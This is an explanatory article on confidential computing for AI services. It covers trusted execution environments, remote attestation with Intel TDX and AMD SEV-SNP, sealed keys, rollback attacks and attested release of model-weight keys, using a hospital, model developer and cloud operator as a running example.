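# Confidential computing for AI: remote attestation, sealed keys and the trust placed in chip vendors

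## What is confidential computing, and what problem does it solve for AI?

Confidential computing lets software run on someone else's machine without the machine's owner being able to read or change the data it is working on. The processor sets aside a protected area for the software that nobody else can enter, including the machine's administrator. It also signs a statement of what software it loaded there, which a remote customer can check. The formal definition in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) refers to protecting "data in use", because data is otherwise exposed while it is being processed.

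Data is easy to encrypt in storage and in transit, and most organisations do so, but it is harder to encrypt while in use. An ordinary processor can only compute on unencrypted data, so a program must first decrypt its data into memory, where whoever runs the machine can read it. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, states that a cloud provider has unrestricted read access to the memory of the virtual machines it hosts.

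### A hospital, a developer and a cloud operator

Suppose a hospital wants to use a language model to summarise patient records. A developer has trained a suitable model but does not give out copies. The developer does not own a data centre, so it rents a machine with a GPU (graphics processing unit, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI) from a cloud operator. The hospital sends its records to the developer's service, which runs on the operator's machine.

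The hospital has reason to fear both companies. An employee of the operator, or an intruder with that employee's password, could copy records out of memory, and the developer could quietly keep them for training. The developer worries about its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, because they sit in the same machine and anyone who copies them has the product. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, an essay on a security practitioner's blog, argues that this worry made the technology urgent, because a model can cost hundreds of millions to train and then run on hardware its owner has never seen. The developer doesn't want the hospital to have the weights either, so it hosts the model instead of shipping it. The operator worries that code its customers bring may break out and reach other customers. It may also prefer not to be able to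 read hospital records, because then nobody could bribe or subpoena an administrator into handing them over.

Confidential computing most directly addresses the fears about the operator. It helps the hospital less against the developer, who writes the software that reads the records, because the hospital can at best learn exactly which software that is.

### The protected area and what it rests on

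The protected area is a trusted execution environment, or TEE. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the field's industry body, requires a TEE to prevent outsiders from viewing or altering the data inside it and from altering the code. Outsiders include the machine's operating system, its administrators and its owner. Chip vendors achieve this mostly by encrypting memory, a process ANSSI describes in three steps. The processor reads data from the memory chips and decrypts it with a key that belongs to that one workload. The program then works on the decrypted data inside the processor. Finally, the processor encrypts the result before sending it back to memory. The keys stay in hardware, where no software can read them, however privileged.

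The promise about code also matters by itself. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that people fairly often suspect organisations of running a different program from the one they claim to run. A developer could advertise a large model but serve a cheaper one, and the hospital would have trouble telling.

Cloud operators mostly rent out virtual machines rather than whole computers. The operator's hypervisor is the software that creates these virtual machines on one physical computer and divides processor time among them. On an ordinary computer, it can read all of their memory. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. The hypervisor still starts it, schedules it and can shut it down, but sees only ciphertext when it reads the VM's private memory. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Much of the appeal is that customers can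 move existing software into a confidential VM without rewriting it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) warns that doing so does not meet the definition of confidential computing until somebody verifies the protection through remote attestation, the check on the processor's signed statement.

The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware, firmware (the low-level software built into devices) and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. A component is called "trusted" because the user has to rely on it, whatever its quality. On an ordinary rented machine, the hospital relies on the processor, the operator's firmware, hypervisor and operating system, and everything the developer installed. A confidential VM removes the operator's layers from the TCB. The hospital must still rely on the chips, their vendors' firmware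 and everything inside the virtual machine, including every software library.

ANSSI found that, in practice, cloud operators often insert their own firmware into the customer's confidential VM, which puts some of the operator's code back in the trusted computing base (TCB). Customers often cannot inspect this firmware.

The root of trust is the component or key that the user trusts without checking, and the later checks depend on it. For a TEE, it is a secret inside the chip, together with the chip vendor's certificate that the secret belongs to a genuine product. If the secret leaks, the later checks still pass but no longer prove anything.

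### Three cryptographic tools

Attestation and key handling use three standard tools. A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 or 384 bits long. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same one, so a program can be identified by its hash. A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. A certificate is a signed statement by somebody else that a public key belongs to, say, a genuine AMD processor. The signer of that certificate needs a certificate too, and the chain ends at a root key that the checker obtained in advance, here the chip vendor's. *Key exchange* lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can overhear. In the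 classic Diffie–Hellman version, both know a number g and a large prime p. One side picks a secret a and sends gᵃ mod p, the other picks b and sends gᵇ mod p, and both can then compute gᵃᵇ mod p. An eavesdropper who sees only the two messages has no practical way to compute it. Key exchange alone does not show who is at the other end, so practical protocols combine it with signatures.

### Who counts as an attacker

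Linux developers have traditionally trusted the machine beneath the operating system and defended against malicious programs and network attackers. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, explains that in a confidential VM they must also defend against the host, meaning the operator's machine and its hypervisor. The host carries all the VM's traffic to disk and network, and it can give the VM a false time or poor randomness. The document adds that a smaller trusted computing base (TCB) is worth having even if nobody believes the host is malicious. It assumes that the chip's protections are present and intact. This is the standard threat model, which treats the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrator as hostile and assumes the chip works as documented.

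ANSSI sorts attackers into four kinds: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, a person with physical access to the server, and the chip manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. Confidential computing is mainly meant to protect against the malicious administrator. It also adds a second layer to the isolation that virtual machines already provide between customers. The threat model excludes the manufacturer because all the other protections depend on its keys.

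Denial of service is also outside the threat model, because the host controls processor time and memory and can switch the virtual machine off at any time. The status of side channels is less clear. A side channel is an indirect trace of a computation, such as its timing or power use, from which an attacker can work out secrets. In the Confidential Computing Consortium's example, a program performs one operation for each 0 in a secret key and two for each 1, so a recording of the chip's power use reveals the key. The consortium wants chip vendors, library authors and application developers to share responsibility for preventing such attacks. Reshetova and Bilbao include side channels among the threats Linux must defend against. ANSSI, however, reports that vendors do not claim to have mitigated several known kinds, including attacks that observe caches or track which memory pages a program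 accesses.

Accounts differ sharply on whether confidential computing protects against physical attacks. In 2022 the Confidential Computing Consortium listed monitoring the memory bus and extracting data from chilled memory chips as threats within scope, and excluded only long or invasive work such as probing a chip under an electron microscope. In 2025 ANSSI wrote that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. By May 2026 the consortium was saying that the technology does not stop all physical attacks and depends on the data centre's own physical security. This promise is narrower than the 2022 one, or at least vaguer, and the consortium's members sell the products. That is awkward for the hospital, which wants protection from the data centre's owner.

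Even within the agreed scope, serious proponents don't promise perfect protection. The consortium's stated aim in 2022 was to make attacks by the machine's owner no longer "economically or logically viable". ANSSI doubts that current products achieve this. It considers them a useful extra layer, but too weak against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. It advises anyone facing such an administrator to find another provider or buy their own hardware.

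### From the TPM to the H100

In the early 2000s, before the cloud business existed, PC makers began fitting computers with a trusted platform module, or TPM, a small chip that stores keys, keeps hashes of the software the computer starts, and can sign that record. A TPM protects only its keys, so the administrator can still read programs and data in main memory. It provoked anger all the same. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the programme "treacherous computing", arguing that a PC able to prove to a film studio what it was running would serve the studio against the PC's owner. His objection also describes confidential computing accurately, since it keeps secrets from the machine's owner, but the owner is now a cloud company and the secrets belong to its customer.

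Intel's SGX followed in 2015. It created *enclaves*, protected areas inside a single program. A timeline on Unmitigated Risk traces the design to copy protection on single-user desktop PCs, a much less hostile setting than a cloud server shared by strangers. Programmers had to split their applications into trusted and untrusted parts, and enclaves could not use GPUs. In 2016, AMD introduced SEV, which instead encrypted the memory of whole virtual machines. Google, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and the Linux Foundation set up the Confidential Computing Consortium in 2019. SEV-SNP came in 2021 and Intel's TDX in 2023. Sources disagree about whether confidential VMs have overtaken enclaves. In October 2025, ANSSI still considered enclaves more popular in commercial use, while the consortium named confidential VMs as the most common kind seven months later.

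In 2022, NVIDIA launched the H100, its first GPU with confidential computing. This was important for AI because a protected CPU does little for the hospital if the records and the weights then have to move to an unprotected GPU.

### Computing on encrypted data instead

Two purely cryptographic methods need no trusted chip. With *fully homomorphic encryption*, the hospital would encrypt a record under a key that never leaves the hospital, and the server would compute on the ciphertext and return an encrypted answer. CKKS, the scheme used in most language-model work, supports little beyond addition, multiplication and shifting values around, so engineers approximate every other function in the model with a polynomial. Each multiplication also reduces the number of further multiplications the ciphertext can support, so the server must periodically restore that capacity with a computationally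 intensive step called bootstrapping.

Running a language model on encrypted data with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) is slow, though much faster than it was. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366 seconds on one H100 GPU to process a prompt of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, with a model of eight billion parameters. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar job took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, before the first word of an answer. In January, *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reported 85 seconds for the prompt and 33 seconds for each output token on eight consumer GPUs. Later conference slides by Park and colleagues reported 15 seconds for the prompt and one second for each output token on eight newer GPUs.

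At one second per token, the method is slow but usable for small models and short secrets if the user is willing to wait. However, Park and colleagues encrypt only 128 tokens of the prompt and process the rest unencrypted, and a patient's file can run to many thousands of tokens. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *SoK* and found no demonstration above eight billion parameters. They put the gap to ordinary inference at roughly four orders of magnitude and judged the method still impractical for many uses where a person is waiting.

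*Secure multi-party computation* splits each number into random-looking shares and gives them to two or more servers, which compute together without any of them seeing the input. *PUMA*, an early system, took about five minutes per token with a seven-billion-parameter model, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports a single 64-token pass through an eight-billion-parameter model in 10.6 seconds, using about 160 gigabytes of key material that works only once. The computation is slower when the servers are far apart. For BERT-large, an older and far smaller model, the same paper reports 3.0 seconds in the laboratory and projects 23.4 seconds over a wide-area network. The input also stays secret only if the two servers never pool their shares, so the hospital would be trusting two companies not to collude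 instead of trusting a chip vendor.

Homomorphic encryption and TEEs also differ in what they protect. In Fan and colleagues' system, the server holds the model's weights unencrypted, so in the hospital's case the operator could read the developer's weights but not the records. Homomorphic encryption alone also gives no assurance that the server ran the promised computation. A TEE is meant to protect the records, the weights and the code together. The Confidential Computing Consortium rates the speed of TEEs between medium and high, and that of homomorphic encryption as low.

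## How does remote attestation show what a distant machine is running?

The hospital cannot inspect the operator's machine and has little reason to trust what the operator says about it, since the operator is the party it fears. The hospital relies instead on the attestation report, a statement signed by the processor.

### The five roles

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the vocabulary that much of the field uses. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published it in 2023. In one of its examples, a healthcare system sends patient records to a machine only after checking that the machine is in a good state.

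| Role | Task | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself, here the attestation report | The confidential VM and the chip beneath it |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | The hospital itself, or a service it picks |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The hospital, before it sends any records |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign properly | The chip vendor, through its certificates |
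| Reference-value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved software should produce | The developer for its service, the chip vendor for its firmware |

One organisation can hold several roles. The developer, for example, is also a relying party when it is about to send its weights to the operator's machine. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key to it, only to a device that passes attestation.

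They also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the other machine that attestation provides evidence about, from trust, which is the hospital's choice. The hospital writes down that choice in advance as an *appraisal policy*, which specifies, for example, which measurements it accepts and how old the firmware may be.

### The challenge and the launch measurement

The hospital's software first sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. If the signed report contains that number, it was produced after the hospital chose the number, so an old report will not pass. A signed timestamp could do the same job, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to rely on an outside one. The nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The measurements in the report may be weeks old, because the machine took them when the VM started.

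Intel (2025) describes the launch measurement in the specification of its TDX module, Intel software that runs in a processor mode the hypervisor can't access. The hypervisor still builds the VM, one page of memory at a time. For each page, the module hashes the page's address in the VM and then its contents, in chunks of 256 bytes. When the hypervisor declares the build finished, the module finalizes the measurement and accepts no more initial pages. The hypervisor may leave the contents of a page out of the hash if the VM is going to wipe that page. It can't use this option to add code undetected, because leaving out contents that should be hashed changes the final hash.

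### The hash chain

The launch measurement covers what the hypervisor loads at the start, typically virtual firmware and a boot loader. The operating system's kernel and the developer's model server start later. For these, TDX has four *runtime measurement registers*, storage slots that begin at zero. Software in the VM can extend a register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. The rule is

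register = SHA384(register ‖ x)

where ‖ joins two strings end to end, SHA384 is a standard hash function, and x is the new item, in practice the item's own hash.

A toy version that replaces SHA384 with simple arithmetic shows the effect. It multiplies the old value by 7, adds the item, squares the sum and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The numbers 5, 8 and 3 stand for the kernel, its settings and the model server.

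- Kernel: (7 × 0 + 5)² = 25, remainder 25
- Settings: (7 × 25 + 8)² = 33,489, remainder 24
- Model server: (7 × 24 + 3)² = 29,241, remainder 44

A verifier that knows the three approved items can repeat the calculation and expect 44. If someone replaces the kernel with an altered one numbered 6, the register ends at 11. The order also matters, because loading the settings before the kernel gives 49.

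With this toy rule, the doctored kernel could still hide the change by extending the register once more with the item 43, which brings it from 11 back to 44. The protection therefore depends on the hash function, and nobody knows a feasible way to find such an item for SHA384.

Each layer of software in the chain must also measure the next one before starting it. The firmware measures the kernel, and the kernel or its start-up scripts measure the model server. A malicious kernel can falsify the measurements of everything that loads after it, but it cannot remove its own hash, which the firmware recorded before the kernel ran.

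### The report

When the nonce arrives, software inside the VM requests a report and passes in the nonce. The field for this data holds up to 64 bytes, according to Intel's *Trust Domain at Runtime*. The chip copies the bytes into the report without interpreting them, so developers also use the field for other purposes, above all to tie the report to an encrypted connection. Secret Network's *AMD SEV-SNP attestation report key fields* describes a working service that fills the field with a fingerprint of the VM's connection certificate and a nonce from the GPU's separate report.

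The rest of a TDX report contains the launch measurement, the four runtime registers, version numbers for the processor and the TDX module, and the VM's settings. A verifier has to check the settings as well as the measurements, because one setting turns on debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read and change the VM's private memory. That setting is in a separate field, so the launch measurement is the same whether or not debug mode is on. A hospital that checked only the measurement could send its records to a VM that the operator can read. AMD's report has an equivalent flag, according to Edgeless Systems, a maker of confidential-computing software.

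TDX reports also contain a hash of any *service VM* that the hypervisor has attached to the customer's VM. The only kind currently supported helps move a VM between physical machines. Intel's specification lets the hypervisor attach one without notifying the customer's VM or getting its approval, so the verifier should check this field too.

### The signature and the certificates behind it

Intel and AMD sign their reports differently. Intel's TDX module attaches a message authentication code, a kind of keyed checksum, which only the same machine can confirm because only its processor holds the key. Since the module cannot produce a signature that outsiders can check, a small SGX enclave on the machine, the *quoting enclave*, has the processor confirm the code and then signs the report with its attestation key. Intel calls the signed report a quote.

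The quoting enclave generates its attestation key at random when it first starts, so a stranger has no reason to trust the key on its own. Another enclave therefore signs the public half of that key with the *provisioning certification key*, for which Intel has issued a certificate. The hospital checks the chain of signatures from Intel's root certificate, through the certificate for the provisioning certification key and the quoting enclave's key, to the quote.

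This arrangement makes TDX depend on the older SGX. Intel's specification describes a newer method for chips with a suitable security engine. The engine certifies the key of a special confidential VM, and that VM signs quotes instead of the enclave.

AMD's method has fewer parts. A security processor on the same chip signs the report itself. The IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft that fits AMD's reports into the RATS vocabulary, describes the attester as specialised hardware that runs only firmware signed by AMD. According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the security processor derives the signing key from a secret unique to the chip and the version numbers of its own boot loader and operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the processor's microcode. To get the matching certificate, the verifier sends the chip's identifier and these four version numbers to AMD's key distribution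 service. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's signing key. AMD publishes a separate pair of root and intermediate certificates for each generation of its server chips.

Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the vendor knows either the attestation key or the secret used to compute it. This lets AMD certify a key that the chip computes for itself, but the hospital then relies on AMD to guard those secrets.

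AMD's report carries one launch measurement and has no counterpart to Intel's runtime registers, so the report covers a service's whole software stack only if that measurement does. Secret Network hashes the firmware, the kernel and its start-up options, two file systems and the file that lists which programs to run. If the developer edits one line of that last file, the measurement changes and every verifier needs a new reference value.

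### The checks and the decision

The documentation of enclaive, another confidential-computing company, lists the verifier's checks for a TDX quote. The verifier looks for its nonce in the quote, follows the signatures up to Intel's certificate, and confirms that Intel has revoked nothing in the chain. It then checks that the firmware versions are current and compares the measurements with the reference values. For this comparison, Birkholz and colleagues allow policies that accept any member of a set, such as the developer's last three releases, or any value in a range, such as every firmware version above a minimum.

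Sakurai's timings imply that checking a TDX report locally takes about 14 milliseconds, and having Microsoft's online service check an SGX report takes about 120 milliseconds. The hospital sends the records only if every check passes. A small security gap remains, because the machine's state can change just after it signs the report.

### When the vendor finds a flaw

A genuine chip with vulnerable firmware still produces a valid signature. Vendors handle this with *security version numbers*, counters they raise when they fix a security flaw. The set of counters for a machine is its TCB version, and the hospital's policy can require a minimum version.

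AMD chips use the firmware's version numbers to derive the signing key, so new firmware gets a new key and a new certificate. A report signed with the old key matches only a certificate for the old version. The January 2025 revision of AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) added a check for memory aliases, meaning two addresses that lead to the same memory cell, in response to the vulnerability CVE-2024-21944. Once a fix like this raises a version number, verifiers can use the certificate to tell repaired machines from unrepaired ones.

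According to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, a host's operator can set the TCB version that appears in attestation reports. A separate command commits the installed firmware, which prevents a return to an earlier committed version and raises the reported version to match. Installing a fix and showing it in reports can therefore be two steps, so a verifier should judge a machine by the version in its report.

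Intel's attestation keys do not depend on the version numbers in this way, so the verifier compares the numbers in the quote with a list that Intel publishes. How quickly a machine can recover depends on where the flaw was:

- A fix to the processor's microcode takes effect only after the whole machine restarts.
- The operator can replace the TDX module without restarting the machine, and newer modules allow this while the customers' VMs keep running.
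- The operator can upgrade the signing enclaves at any time, but a new version of the one that holds the provisioning certification key also needs a new certificate from Intel.

When the module is repaired by replacing it under a running VM, the VM may already have leaked secrets. A TDX report therefore contains two version numbers for the module, one from when the VM was created and one from when the report was made. A cautious hospital can require both to be recent.

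When one machine's key has leaked and no update will help, the vendor adds the machine's certificate to a revocation list. Intel's *Attestation Services* describes the public service that supplies verifiers with certificates, revocation lists and TCB information. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains that these files currently expire 30 days after download. A verifier that waits until they expire to download new ones could keep accepting a revoked machine for almost a month. Sakurai adds that somebody must first report the compromise to the vendor, which may then take time to act.

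The hospital, rather than any vendor, has to decide how strict to be. If it rejects every outdated machine on the day a flaw becomes public, it may lose the service until the operator has restarted its servers. A grace period keeps the service running, but on machines with a publicly known flaw.

### Who runs the verifier

Anyone can check a TDX quote from anywhere. Intel publishes free sample code, and its instructions list the VM's owner, the host's owner and any remote party as possible verifiers. The mathematics is the same whoever does the check, but the choice of verifier changes whom the hospital relies on.

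If the hospital runs the verifier itself, it doesn't have to trust any additional party. But it must handle each vendor's format, refresh the revocation lists and get new reference values whenever the developer updates the service. A 2026 draft among the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* says it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to be able to do this, and that they typically leave the work to a verifier. If someone else runs the verifier, the hospital only has to check the verifier's signature, in a format that can be the same for all chips, but whoever controls the verifier can approve any machine.

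That makes the operator a poor choice. Microsoft, for example, both rents out confidential VMs and runs an attestation service. A customer who accepts that service's result for a Microsoft machine is still relying on the operator's word, even though the result is signed. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the relying party could first require the verifier to attest to its own state. This helps, but the hospital must then check at least one report without the verifier's help.

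Chip vendors also offer attestation services, such as Intel Trust Authority and NVIDIA's service for its GPUs. The hospital already depends on the vendor's root key, so using the vendor's service adds no new company to trust. But the hospital then relies on the vendor for more, because the company that built the chip and certified its key also checks the report. An outage at the vendor could also stop the hospital from sending anything.

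An independent company would separate these functions, but the customer would have to rely on it too. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and Melara, of Intel Labs, proposed a hierarchy of such services in 2025. The services would examine a workload and endorse properties that a customer can understand, because a bare hash means little to most people. The Intel slides for the proposal leave open who would run the services and how they would earn money. It seems better for a hospital with an IT department to check the signatures itself and buy help with the reference values, since the signature check costs little and is fully automatic.

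The report can reach the verifier by different routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the *background-check model*, the hospital receives the report and forwards it to the verifier, much as an employer calls an applicant's former employer. In the *passport model*, the VM sends its report to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to one customer after another. The verifier then doesn't need to learn who the customers are, but the result each customer sees may be hours old.

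### What a valid report leaves out

A valid report is evidence only that a genuine chip running the listed firmware versions started a VM with the reported contents and settings, and that software inside that VM supplied the 64 bytes included in the report. Even that assumes nobody has extracted the signing key or broken the chip's isolation.

The report does not contain the machine's location. A server in a guarded data centre and one on an attacker's workbench can run the same VM and produce equally valid reports. The reports differ in the chip's identifier, but the hospital can't work out the location from it unless somebody has published a list of where each chip is.

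The report also doesn't normally name the machine's owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) write in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* that attestation alone cannot show whether the cloud company that claims to host a workload really operates the machine. The owner field in TDX refers to the VM's owner, and the hypervisor fills it in.

AMD partly solves this for large cloud companies with an alternative signing key, described by Sakurai, that it ties to one registered cloud provider. The certificate then shows which provider the report came from. Bronk and colleagues, who work at Intel, propose that owners sign statements listing the identifiers of their own machines. Their format has no built-in way to revoke a statement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. A server sold after one year could therefore keep its old owner's endorsement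 for another four. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. Sakurai's own design works across Intel, AMD and Arm chips, includes revocation lists and adds about five milliseconds to each check. All three schemes rely on the named organisation to track and guard its machines.

For the hospital, the report's largest omission is what the software does. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't describe its behavior, so if the developer's approved release logs every prompt, the report for that release is still valid. The launch measurement also stays the same if an intruder exploits a bug in the model server an hour after it starts. The runtime registers change only when software in the VM extends them, and an intruder would have no reason to do that.

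## Where do the secret keys come from, and what does it mean to seal them?

After the hospital accepts a report, it still needs a way to send records that only the software described in that report can read. That takes an encryption key, and the hospital has to know who else could have a copy.

### Three kinds of key

The processor makes the memory-encryption key and keeps it only while the confidential VM runs, so it can't protect anything on disk.

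The chip derives a sealing key from an internal secret and the identity of the program that requests the key. It can derive the same key again after a restart, so the key is suitable for stored data.

Software inside the VM generates the third kind of key. These keys typically come from the random-number generator of the VM's operating system or cryptographic library, according to *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF. The chip vendor doesn't make these keys and has no copy.

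Whether the vendor could compute a sealing key depends on how it created the chip's secret. Intel's SGX processors contain two root keys. According to enclaive, Intel generates the key used for attestation on a dedicated security device in its own facility. Intel (2016) tells developers that it does not know the other key, which is used to derive sealing keys, but customers cannot verify this.

### Encrypting to a key made inside the TEE

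A key of the third kind protects the hospital's records in transit. After the VM starts, it generates a key pair for a key exchange and keeps the private half in its protected memory. It then puts a hash of the public half into the 64-byte field of its attestation report.

The hospital checks the report, hashes the public key it received and compares the result with the hash in the report. If they match, it completes the key exchange, encrypts a record with the shared key and sends the ciphertext with its own public value. The operator carries this traffic but sees only public values and ciphertext.

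The operator could try to substitute its own public key, but the hash in the report would no longer match. It could also start its own VM to request a genuine report for that key, but the VM would have to run different software, so its measurement would be wrong. Google Cloud supplies software for both ends of the exchange, which lets an app send prompts that only the attested server can decrypt.

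The scheme still relies on the approved software to keep the private key secret. Sardar and colleagues stress that, because the chip doesn't interpret the 64 bytes, a valid report doesn't show how the software generated the key or whether it gave anybody a copy. The hospital can learn that only by examining the program that the measurement identifies.

A key that exists only in the VM's memory is gone when the VM stops. For a single conversation this is an advantage, because nobody can seize the key later to decrypt recorded traffic. Anything that has to survive a restart needs another method.

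### How sealing works

Sealing means encrypting data under a key that only a given chip running given software can derive again. In simplified form, the chip computes

key = KDF(chip secret, identity, version)

A key derivation function (KDF) mixes its inputs into a key, and changing any input gives an unrelated key. The program requesting the key never receives the chip secret. It also can't use a false identity, because the processor supplies the identity from its record of what it loaded.

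Suppose the developer's model server seals a file of session notes and writes it to the operator's disk. After a power cut, the operator restarts the same program on the same machine. The chip's secret and the program's identity are unchanged, so the program gets the same key and can open the file. If the operator runs its own program to read the notes, that program has a different identity and gets a key that can't open the file. The file can't be opened on another machine either, because that machine's chip has a different secret.

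SGX offers a choice of two identities. MRENCLAVE is a hash of the exact program, and MRSIGNER identifies whoever signed it. The trusted platform module (TPM) keeps a secret together with a list of expected register values, instead of deriving a key from measurements. It releases the secret only while its registers hold those values. These registers work much like TDX's runtime registers.

| Data bound to | After a software update | What else can open it |
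|---|---|---|
| Exact program (MRENCLAVE) | The new version can't open it | Only identical copies on the same chip |
| Signer (MRSIGNER) | The new version can open it | Other programs by the same signer on the same chip, within one product number |
| TPM registers | Locked if any measured component has changed | Any software that can use the TPM while the registers match |

A TPM also releases its secret into unprotected main memory, while an SGX program receives its key inside the enclave.

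The choice between the two SGX identities determines how much power the developer has over old data. If the hospital's notes are sealed to the developer's signature, the developer can later sign a program that opens the file and sends the contents anywhere. Sealing to the exact program prevents this but makes updates harder. Intel's simplest sealing function uses the signer by default, so a hospital concerned about this should ask which identity the developer chose.

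### Updates and broken machines

Suppose release 6 of the model server has a security hole and the developer ships release 7 with a higher security version number. If the notes are bound to the exact program, release 7 cannot open them. Release 6 has to unseal the notes, check an attestation report from release 7 and send the notes to it over an encrypted channel. This works only if the developer already built the handover into release 6.

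With signer binding, release 7 gets the version-6 key from the processor, opens the file and seals it again with the version-7 key. The processor doesn't give a program the key for a higher version than its own, so release 6 can't read what release 7 has sealed.

However, the operator may have kept a copy of the old file. It can reinstall release 6, exploit the hole and read everything the service sealed before the update. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) calls this a software rollback attack and cites a practical demonstration on TrustZone, the TEE technology in Arm processors. Resealing the data doesn't help, because nobody can make the operator delete the old copy. The developer would need a key that release 6 can no longer obtain, which means keeping the key somewhere other than the chip.

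A broken processor causes the opposite problem. As Intel's *Video Series* explains, a program can unseal data only on the system that sealed it, so when the chip fails, the data is lost. Moving a service to another machine has the same effect. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) warned that an existing method for moving enclaves left their sealed data behind, and suggested sealing data under a key that could move with the enclave. Without such a key, sealing suits data that a service can rebuild or fetch again, not the only copy of a hospital's data.

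### Rollback to an old state

Sealing lets a program detect altered data but not outdated data. *Chimera* (2026) points out that an attacker who controls the operating system can give a restarted program an old sealed file, which the program will accept as genuine. For example, if the hospital removes an employee from the list of permitted users, the operator could restore yesterday's list.

*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that allows ten guesses at a PIN and stores the number of guesses on disk. The attacker makes ten guesses, crashes the TEE, restores the disk to its state before the first guess and starts again. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities, so the attacker can try them all in a thousand rounds without breaking the encryption.

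The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number that can only go up. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes how several systems use one. The program hashes each stored item and combines the hashes into a single digest. It then raises the counter and gets a signature over the digest and the new count. When it restarts, it checks the signature, compares the stored count with the live counter, and checks the data against the digest. If the live counter is 42 and the stored count is 41, the program rejects the data.

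The counter has to be somewhere the attacker can't reset or replace it. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* shows why a counter on the same machine as the program may not be enough. In its example, the attacker copies a package of sealed state marked 1, then lets the program continue on the old machine, where the count rises past 1. The attacker then restarts the program on a new machine with the original package. The new machine's counter is also at 1, so the program accepts the stale state.

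Chu and colleagues keep copies of the data on other machines instead. Their system works below the file system, so existing applications need no changes. When an application requires a write to reach the disk before it continues, the system waits for the backup copy too. It copies all other writes in the background. The system added at most 19% overhead in most tests, including one with the PostgreSQL database. In a mail-server test that constantly forces writes to disk, throughput overhead was 71% and latency was 2.7 times as high.

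With a counter, the program can detect the rollback and refuse to run, but it may have lost its data. The backup copies let it recover and continue, but they don't protect a badly written program. If the PIN program tests a guess before the new count has reached the disk, an attacker can crash it after the test and before the write finishes. The guess then isn't counted, even though the attacker hasn't rolled anything back.

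Operators also have legitimate reasons to restore an old state, such as recovering from a faulty update. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* argues for allowing secure rollback with an audit trail rather than banning rollback.

### Releasing the key to encrypted weights

An AI service runs on many machines that constantly start and stop. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a post by Confidential AI, a company that sells such services, explains that these machines need a long-lived shared secret, which a key tied to one chip can't provide. In attested key release, a *key broker* holds the secret and gives it only to a TEE whose report passes a check.

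The developer from the earlier example could use it to run its model on the operator's machines:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random weight key and copies the encrypted file to the operator's storage. The file may be hundreds of gigabytes, but the key is only about 32 bytes.
2. The developer gives the weight key to the broker, along with a policy that lists the acceptable measurements and minimum firmware versions and says whether the GPU must pass a check too.
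3. A confidential VM starts on the operator's machine. It generates a *transport key* pair in protected memory and asks the broker for a nonce.
4. The VM obtains an attestation report that covers the nonce and its public transport key.
5. The broker acts as the verifier and checks the report against the policy. If anything is wrong, it sends no key.
6. The broker encrypts the weight key to the public transport key, a step called wrapping, and sends the result.
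7. The VM unwraps the weight key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

Wrapping the key stops the operator from obtaining it by forwarding a genuine VM's report. The operator can intercept the reply, but only that VM has the private key that decrypts it.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* divides the work among more components. The broker forwards the evidence to a separate attestation service, which can send the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA for checking. If the evidence passes, the VM receives a token and exchanges it for the key.

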